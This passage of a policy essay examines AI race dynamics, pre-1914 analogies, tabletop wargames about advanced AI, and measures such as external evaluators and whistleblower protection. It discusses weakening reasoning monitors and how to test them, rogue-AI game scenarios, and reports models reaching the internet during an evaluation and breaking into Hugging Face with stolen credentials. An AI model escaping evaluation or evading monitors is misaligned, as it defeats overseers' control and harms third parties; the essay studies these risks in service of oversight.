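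Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks a faster AI race might be safer. In the RAND collection, she argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, because governments may then miscalculate. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, replies in effect that speed makes companies careless, and that commercial rivalry is already making them so. Kreps may be right that uncertainty is dangerous, but a government in a race has strong reasons to hide its progress, so a faster race would not necessarily reduce that uncertainty.

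### How far the comparison with 1914 goes

Several of these writers draw on military history. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars, and proposes mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller borrow from the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Rendall and colleagues offer the closest parallel with the years before 1914. They observe that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and cite Jack Snyder on how groups with privileged information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies can gain money and lighter regulation from a race, much as armies before 1914 gained money and independence from plans to attack.

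The belief in a decisive advantage also has several of the effects that Van Evera attributed to the belief that attackers have the advantage. It encourages governments to move first. It makes a temporary lead look like an opportunity that will soon pass, as Germany's lead looked to its generals because of Russia's army programme. It also encourages secrecy, which leaves other governments to guess how near the danger is. AI capabilities are harder to measure than army corps are to count, so two countries may each think that they are ahead, or that they are about to be overtaken.

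The comparison between the AI race and the pre-1914 cult of the offensive is weakest on whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Officers before 1914 kept their belief in attack by explaining away the losses of recent wars, whereas nobody has any experience of superintelligence. A secret mobilisation in 1914 could gain only a few days, but a lead of several months in AI might be worth years of progress, or very little if spies can copy the models. Sceptics who call the race a new cult of the offensive are assuming that a lead would not be decisive, which is the main point in dispute.

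Private companies are the main actors in AI, which has no real counterpart in 1914. Moltke could have kept the eastern deployment by ordering his staff to keep preparing it. American AI companies compete with one another as well as with China, so they would probably keep racing even if the government stopped believing in a decisive advantage. They also have reasons to be open that armies lacked, since they sell their models and publish test scores. A rival government can therefore see much of their progress without spying, though it cannot see unreleased models this way, and public tests reveal little about military uses. Even this is more openness than in 1914, when Germany's neighbours did not know that its mobilisation would begin with an attack on Liège.

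There are other objections to such analogies. Historians still dispute whether the belief in attack did much to cause the First World War, so it cannot prove that a belief in decisive AI would cause another war. Writers can also choose the war that suits their argument, citing 1914 to urge restraint or the 1930s, when France found reasons not to act until its options were worse, to urge speed. And wars between states offer no precedent for people losing control of the technology itself, a danger that Rendall and colleagues consider new.

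Civilian history may be a better guide to much of the subject, since most AI is a commercial product. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) on AI and global security describes Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that began certifying product safety in the 1890s. Its standards entered building codes and insurance requirements and became compulsory in practice. But people compare AI to 1914 because of the motive to gain power over other countries, and nobody was buying electrical equipment for that reason.

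### Safety plans that depend on reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers often use a second model to read this reasoning and the actions that follow, and to stop anything harmful. This approach assumes that the written reasoning reflects what the first model is really doing and includes the important steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published in December for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

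An assumption like this can be sound when people adopt it but stop being so while they are still using the plan built on it. Until 1912, the German navy was right to expect a close British blockade, but it kept building for one afterwards. The German army knew that Russia was mobilising faster, but kept its plan to attack France first.

A weakening monitor is harder to notice than a new railway. Suppose a company's AI agents try something forbidden a hundred times a month. The monitor catches 95 of these attempts at first and 70 two years later. The company sees fewer alerts and may conclude that its agents are behaving better, although the monitor now misses 30 attempts instead of 5. To tell better behavior from a weaker monitor, the company would have to plant forbidden attempts of its own and count how many the monitor caught.

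Faster progress makes the expiry date more important. If forecasters underestimated AI's pace by as much as Todd found, a developer that expects to have several years to replace its monitoring may have far less time. Unlike the German navy, which could not have built a different fleet in two years, a developer can change its software quickly, but only if it has found a replacement that works.

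## Tabletop exercises on advanced AI, 2020–2026

Planners have tested some of their assumptions about advanced AI in tabletop exercises. Since 2020, academics, research institutes, AI companies and several governments have run games in which players act as ministers, generals or chief executives as AI improves. They have run hundreds of these games, but outsiders can trace very few decisions to them.

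### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Academics have been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players sit round a table with cards and dice, usually in four teams. Each team represents a government, such as that of the United States or China, or a company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and its players act as government leaders or executives. A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that they had worked hard on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work".

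The following turn and its numbers are invented to show how the parts of the game fit together. The facilitators, acting as umpires, announce that AI agents can now handle most office work. Each team then confers in private. The American company has six units of research effort. It puts four into a more capable model, one into a product that will earn money and one into safety. The American government has no laboratory, but it has money, laws, diplomats and an army, and it drafts a rule requiring safety tests. The company's chief executive walks over and promises that safety comes first. The Chinese government publicly proposes a treaty. It also hands the facilitators a secret note ordering its spies to steal the American model.

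The facilitators decide what happens. They roll dice for the research, and the new model works. They think the company's security is weak, so they rule that the theft will succeed on a three or higher. They roll a four, so they tell the Chinese team that it has a copy of the model and tell the Americans nothing. At the start of the next turn the two countries are level, but the Americans don't know it.

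The facilitators' threshold of three or higher on a six-sided die gives the spies a two in three chance of success on each attempt. If they try once a turn for three turns, they have a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the facilitators had required five or higher, that chance would still be 70 per cent. Theft would therefore occur in most games under either rule, so its frequency would be weak evidence of how hard it is to rob a real AI company.

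### Forty-three games, remembered

"Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics" (2024) describes what the developers of Intelligence Rising learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies in the game generally raced one another. Executives stressed safety to governments but often neglected it inside the firm. Teams stole one another's models, and governments responded slowly. A government that thought it was losing sometimes used military force to stop the leading side from deploying a system that would transform the world. Teams made international agreements but had trouble keeping them.

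The study's main weakness is that its evidence consists of three facilitators' recollections. These do not show how many of the 43 games contained a race or a theft, or how often a team that chose restraint did well. Facilitators also make the rulings, so one who expects theft to be easy will set a low threshold for it to succeed, see many thefts, and remember theft as a lesson of the game, even without intending to steer it.

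The finding about executives is less open to this objection, because players decide for themselves, without dice, whether to promise safety to a minister and then spend the money elsewhere. Different people chose to do this over four years, which is fair evidence of how people behave when the rules reward being first. It is weaker evidence about real executives, who have to deal with lawyers, employees and customers, and who would live with the consequences.

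Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to who held power in the United States. In March 2025 he still hoped to show the game to officials in Washington, especially those in the Trump administration.

### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND's "Day After" exercises last two hours and require no preparation, so busy officials are easier to recruit. Ten to sixteen people play the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security, with a facilitator as national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Notetakers record the discussion.

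Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND Europe took the same format to Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila.

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis |
|---|---|---|
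| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; then an American company says it has got there and asks for government support |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack through cars, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, rogue AI agents turn out to be responsible and are spreading worldwide |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons |
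| FlowGPT (Europe) | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; then a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download |

In the rogue-AI scenario, players' advice depended on whom they blamed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players who suspected China saw an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move around Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The government could not do both, so players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

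The conflict between those two responses is useful to know about before a crisis. The players' wish for faster attribution is less informative, because any group would have asked for it when the scenario withheld the attacker's identity. Nobody played China, so the exercise could not show whether Beijing would have helped.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the game Two Moonshots. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, even at some risk to stability between the United States and China. Players more worried about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with China. The game revealed a disagreement that players already had, but it could not show which side was right.

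*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on Viral Uplift, an exercise that involved 119 participants, including senior officials and subject specialists. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and about whether AI changes the biological threat or merely adds to it. They gave the highest priority to better surveillance for new diseases and earlier warning. A government could adopt that advice without settling these disagreements about AI, since the same equipment would detect a natural epidemic.

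Ten runs are also better evidence than four. If only half of all groups would react a certain way, the chance of seeing that reaction in every run is one in sixteen with four runs and about one in a thousand with ten.

The European sessions put fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time in the role of a cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that players lost time debating whether they had a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. In the scenario, their government had publicly funded the company whose model the criminals were using. Acting against the firm meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset, and the only assessment of the model's risks came from the firm. This is a mild form of plan lock-in, and the players ran into it within two hours.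 In the second turn, a downloadable rival model meant that the government could no longer control the danger through one company.

The designers' questions limit what all these exercises can find. RAND's analysts look for the issues that troubled the players, the capabilities they wished they had and the plans they thought somebody should write, so each report lists things governments lack. Players have no budget, so they never have to say what they would give up, whereas Eisenhower's Solarium teams had to estimate the cost of their strategies. The designers also write the second turn in advance, so the players' first decisions cannot prevent it.

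Participants' experience varied too. Smith and colleagues report that 50 people played the rogue-AI scenario, 17 of them current or former government officials. The third run had one official and nine junior analysts among its twelve players, while the fourth had only officials. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from funders who also support research on AI risk, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

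### Starting from the AI 2027 story

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit group of forecasters that published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive. Its members have also run a tabletop exercise more than thirty times, according to its *About Us* page. Each session lasts four hours and has eight to fourteen players. Play begins at the story's April 2027, by which time an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction.

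Most runs end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks occur in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have escalated into a world war. In some runs, the governments let the leading company take power, and the AI may or may not follow human intentions.

Steven Adler, in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, describes playing the AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI became steadily more capable as the game went on. He began by rolling dice. In some versions, the player draws the AI's goals at random from a set that includes good, bad and mixed ones, so the other players cannot know its goals. Adler noted that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he did, a problem for any game about superintelligence. The facilitators can compensate by ruling generously for the AI, but then the outcome depends on how clever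 they imagine it to be.

Results from the tabletop game cannot confirm the scenario in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, and the game now starts partway through its story, so a run that ends the same way is partly a product of that story. Because players start with a superhuman AI programmer and a stolen model, they have little chance of exploring a future in which progress is slow or security holds.

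The organisers have varied some of their assumptions, which is more informative. One player has described two variants. In the first, a competent American government feared disaster and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was competent and alarmed, everyone else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. Two plays cannot establish much, but they suggest that who is willing and able to lead a pause matters more than how cleverly the players bargain afterwards, a claim that people outside the game can examine.

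Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff, and journalists have taken part in the exercise. The organisers report that many participants found it helpful for thinking about how AGI might go. Adler makes a similar claim about himself in his title.

### AI systems as players

Human role-players are expensive, and few can play a foreign government convincingly. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University used an AI instead. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) describes the game, in which fifteen defence attachés and other officers from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort, and the allies had to decide what it was and how to respond.

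The institute gave the model a long prompt that assigned weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime. A penalty for escalation combined the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model produced a single national decision based on these weights and the penalty. A gamemaster checked its moves only for obvious errors.

The AI played Russia coherently and kept its pressure just short of war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and sent underwater craft whose role it could deny. These moves split the allies between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the argument in public.

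Four outside specialists on Russia thought the AI too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat and never lashed out. Wolfe attributes this partly to the escalation penalty, which favoured caution, and partly to language models' tendency to give measured, consensus-style answers. The instruction also adjusted the weights as events unfolded, for example by adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force, but such small changes had little effect on the AI's behaviour.

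The AI also got facts wrong. The Latvian attaché noticed that it had justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a 1974 shipping convention that provides for no such zones. The AI offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. Wolfe's test did not compare the AI with a human team playing Russia, so it shows that an AI can put officers under pressure but not that it does so better or more accurately than a person.

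In a tabletop exercise on 21 July 2026, a bipartisan group from two House committees defended American transport against a Chinese cyber campaign during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented operations played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side divided tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens there than the other side. The agent attacked West Coast ports first and then moved to the software the Americans had left exposed.

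CSIS presents this as evidence of how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, but the rules may explain much of the agent's success. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the attacker can see or guess the defence. If the defender puts two tokens on each of ten targets, the attacker can put five on each of four targets and win them all. No other defence does better, because the four weakest targets never hold more than eight tokens in total, and the attacker can always beat them with twelve more. Even a simple program would find the gaps. To show what the training added, CSIS would have to run the same game with an untrained attacker.

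League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players take both sides in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. They conclude that nobody yet knows what makes such players escalate. It could be the models' training text, the instructions or the scenario. Until somebody separates these causes, an organiser may be able to make the enemy cautious or reckless by changing a few lines of the prompt, perhaps without realising it. One clear advantage of AI players is that they can play the same crisis hundreds of times under different instructions, showing how far the instructions decide the outcome.

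Armed forces are pressing ahead with AI in wargaming. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, October 2026) reports a Marine Corps tournament of humans against AI and the first conference on AI in wargaming at the US Naval War College, where officers once gamed the war with Japan.

### Exercises that led somewhere

The clearest case of a decision following an AI exercise comes from the US Army. In September 2025 the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, brought together about 15 chief executives for an exercise. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), it launched Project ARIA, a programme to put AI models in the hands of front-line units and to automate budgeting and supply. In a second exercise, on 27 April 2026, 14 executives from firms including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI faced a simulated enemy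 whose AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond.

Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the second event as a seminar in which each executive offered suggestions and officers asked questions. Afterwards the Army planned to buy some of the suggested tools and test them in two cyber defence units. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, had written down 19 points to follow up, none of which was a product. He also told his staff to work out when AI agents may act without human approval.

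Unlike most of the others, these exercises included people who could spend money and change rules. But they were poor tests, because the Army asked which existing tools would speed up its use of AI, and the people answering worked for companies that sell such tools. The Army had also set aside money for quick purchases before the game. The games acquainted people with an idea but did not test whether the tools work. Eubank's question about human approval is the more interesting result, because it did not follow from what the Army had set out to buy.

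After the congressional game, CSIS urged Congress to extend grants for state and local cyber defence and to pass a bill that members had introduced in June, a month before the exercise. The bill may be a good one, but it did not result from the game. CSIS also proposed testing draft laws against an AI opponent, an idea that came from the game.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian research institute. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately to assess the most challenging scenarios, and calls its findings preliminary. The office's involvement put the discussion close to people with authority, but we cannot infer from it what they did next.

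AI companies are best placed to act on what they learn from a game, but the public knows least about their games. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reports that leading labs are running Pentagon-style war games. In the title scenario, the disaster has already happened and the company has to deal with public anger. Such a game may prepare executives for the politics of a catastrophe, but it cannot show whether their safeguards would have prevented it.

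Military organisations have kept imperfect records of their own games, as the blacked-out report on Proud Prophet shows, and still do. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, describes the Pentagon's central wargame database as "a desert of half-documented exercises". RAND does better, publishing its scenarios, its methods and a summary of who played. But its after-action reports are summaries by its own analysts, so readers cannot see which player said what or how a discussion developed.

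Evidence of what players did after the games is missing. RAND's facilitators ask players at the end of the second turn to reconsider their first advice, so the notes may show people changing their minds within two hours. They do not show whether anyone went back to a ministry and wrote a plan. No one has published a comparison of officials who played with similar officials who did not, which would let researchers separate the effect of a game from that of another year of AI news.

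In July 2026, a little over a year after RAND first ran the rogue-AI scenario, OpenAI revealed that its models had reached the internet during a cyber evaluation and used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was far smaller than the one in the scenario, and OpenAI could identify the models as its own, so nobody had to choose between blaming China and asking for its help. But it was still an attack by AI agents that no government had ordered. Some of RAND's players had been serving officials, but no public account shows whether any of them used what they had practised.

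## Arrangements that could keep AI plans open to correction

A tabletop exercise lasts an afternoon, and nobody has shown that it changes how officials plan. Throughout the year, an organisation can also put dates on its assumptions, keep a second plan ready, fund an office to question its strategy, let outsiders test its work and publish the results, and protect employees who object. Armed forces have tried most of these arrangements, and by December 2026 AI developers and governments had begun to copy some of them.

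### Assumptions with an expiry date

In 1973 Israeli intelligence did not revisit its belief that Egypt would hold back until it had Scud missiles, even after the Scuds had arrived. A planning staff can guard against this by listing the evidence for each assumption, the date when somebody last checked it, and the observation that will force a review. A developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning might record that its monitor catches 90 per cent of the forbidden actions that staff plant as a test. It might also record that staff will repeat the test every month, and that AI agents will lose access to the company's code if the rate falls below 80 per cent.

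Many organisations review their plans once a year, and AI now advances too fast for that. METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached 27 hours for the best public models, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

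| Time between reviews | Growth in the time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10-fold | About 270 hours |
| Six months | 3.2-fold | About 86 hours |
| Three months | 1.8-fold | About 48 hours |
| One month | 1.2-fold | About 33 hours |

With yearly reviews, a board that approved a safety plan when AI agents could do three or four days' work would next look at it when they could do nearly seven weeks' work. At the pace of early 2025, the length of work agents could do would have grown a little more than threefold in a year. A company now has to review its plan every six months to face as much change between reviews as it did then with yearly ones.

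The company could also hold a review whenever the horizon passes a set length, such as 50 hours, instead of on fixed dates. The review would then come sooner if progress sped up and later if it slowed. But estimates of the horizon are imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, which would put yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present pace, an error that large might make the review about four months late.

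The test also becomes less informative as models improve. METR reported in early 2026 (*Progress Report*) that models had nearly exhausted even its expanded set of tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. If he is right, a review that depended on the chart would come far too early. A trigger works better when it measures the assumption directly. For example, the share of planted actions that a monitor catches is better evidence of whether the monitor still works than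 any general score.

Somebody also has to decide when a trigger has been met. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that brings "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. In a public report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. In it, the company put its central estimate just below two, called that figure more likely too high than too low, and added that it might plausibly have passed two. METR, which read this version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. "Not yet" and "about two" were both defensible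 readings of the same numbers, and someone other than the company should make the ruling, because a company will usually prefer the reading that lets it carry on.

### Keeping a second plan ready

The Kaiser had no alternative plan to choose on 1 August 1914 because the staff had stopped updating the eastern deployment sixteen months earlier. An AI developer could avoid being left without an alternative by working out in advance how it would serve its customers if it had to withdraw its newest model, or how its engineers would work if they had to switch off their agents for a month. A government could draft orders for a pause in AI training even if it does not expect to want one. To be useful, such plans need the detail that Eisenhower demanded of the Solarium teams, including costs and timetables.

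Developers can pause work on their models, at least for a while. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Whether OpenAI planned the pause in advance or improvised it is not public. This matters because a company that improvises its first pause may find a second one harder once more of its work depends on the models it would be pausing.

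A second timetable would have meant a great deal of extra work for Moltke's staff, and a second plan would cost a company money. Suppose keeping one ready costs 20 million dollars a year, and the company estimates a 2 per cent chance each year of needing it. The plan then pays for itself if it would save more than a billion dollars when needed. The 2 per cent is the doubtful number. Moltke put the chance of a war without France close to zero, and by that estimate he was right to save the work. People who did not write the main plan should estimate the chance of needing a second one.

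The evidence for keeping a second plan comes mostly from crises in which a leader wanted an alternative and had none. Nobody counts the alternatives that staffs maintained for decades and never used. Joffre's success gives some support for keeping options open, since his plan left him free to move his armies and he recovered from his defeats in time for the Marne.

### An assessment office outside the chain of command

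The officers who could have questioned a doctrine usually had to carry it out. But for more than fifty years the Pentagon also had a small office that commanded nobody and had no war plan of its own to defend. CNAS (2025), an American defence research institute, traces this Office of Net Assessment to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger and the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger. The office gave the secretary independent comparisons of American and Soviet military power, with the trends in each and the problems likely to follow. Andrew Marshall, its first director, stayed until 2015. It had about a dozen staff and cost 10 to 20 million dollars a year out of a Pentagon budget of about 850 billion, according to a New York Times article quoted by the blog Joe.My.God.

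On 13 March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that his memo moved all its employees to other jobs and cancelled related contracts. The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025) adds that he wanted a plan for a replacement within 30 days. A spokesman said that the department would rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities" (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). The order did not settle what the new office would do, and staff who must follow the secretary's priorities will find it hard to tell him that those priorities are mistaken.

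The old office's achievements are difficult to judge. An opinion article in The Hill credits Marshall with seeing the threat from China while the rest of the department focused on Iraq and Afghanistan. Many of his defenders had worked with him, and the Dupuy Institute itself did contract research for the office. Admirers remember the forecasts that came true, much as Nimitz remembered the games at Newport, and the office kept too much secret for outsiders to count the ones that did not. Britain thought the model worth copying, and in 2020 its defence secretary announced an Office for Net Assessment and Challenge.

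The nearest counterpart to Marshall's office in AI is the UK AI Security Institute. It sells no models, and its December 2026 report on monitoring questioned an assumption developers rely on. But it studies other people's technology, whereas Marshall's office also judged its own side's strategy. An AI company could set up such an office cheaply. It would share the weakness that the Pentagon exposed in Marshall's office, since the chief executive whose strategy it questioned could close it with a memo. Giving the board control of its budget and the appointment of its head would help.

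### Testers who may publish

General Van Riper's report on how the controllers scripted Millennium Challenge stayed out of public view for more than twenty years. American weapons testing has a legal safeguard against such secrecy. A law quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) requires the Pentagon's director of operational testing to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified report at the same time, so the managers of a weapons programme can't hide a bad result by classifying it.

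People who test AI models inside the companies have no such legal backing, and publish on terms that they negotiate with the companies. Until recently most of them saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, also points out that some of the worst dangers come from models that a company uses internally long before it sells them.

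In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. METR was already working inside Anthropic by then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the new access for a METR team. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

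Anthropic can still redact parts of independent assessments of its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and to say whether its conclusions depended on that material, and it printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

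Readers therefore got the conclusion without most of the reasoning, and many acted on it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier within five days, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Before the report, the most bullish of them had put even odds on its arriving before 2029. METR's own staff had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes the finding more credible than if they had expected it.

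The harshest criticism of the arrangement came before that report. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR shares a building with employees of AI companies, has about 35 staff to Anthropic's thousands, and accepts free use of the models it judges. Anthropic can also dismiss METR's staff, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors because they work for the state. The November report weakens the suggestion that METR would go easy on Anthropic, but METR still works at the company's invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw after a report it disliked.

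OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The other two, Apollo and the research lab Transluce, have published their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

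| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | OpenAI may ask for redactions; Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
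| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo might end its four months in the pilot unable to say whether the models can act against their users.

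If Apollo is right about where the worst dangers arise, the ban on publishing results from internal models is the most serious of these limits. Transluce's complete findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them even if the public does not. Both assessors are also allowed to say if OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Van Riper had no such right, and the public learned how much the controllers had interfered only when the documents were released.

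### Employees who object

Organisations accept an assigned critic more easily than an employee who objects unasked, although experiments suggest that the employee makes colleagues think more. Before the October 2023 attack on Israel, the most specific warnings came unasked from junior staff, and their superiors dismissed the warnings.

Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has barred developers of the largest models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who reports a danger to them may have less protection than one who goes to the attorney general, even though the evaluators are the outsiders best able to understand it.

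The gap became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that the company had given him a different reason, the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of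 its short-term interests.

OpenAI has not publicly described the information, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both may be partly true, since a company has to be able to enforce rules on secrets that a rival or a spy would want, and a researcher can break such a rule while doing work the company asked for. The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". The letter's writers had an interest in saying so, but an employee who had watched three colleagues lose their jobs would have good reason to be careful.

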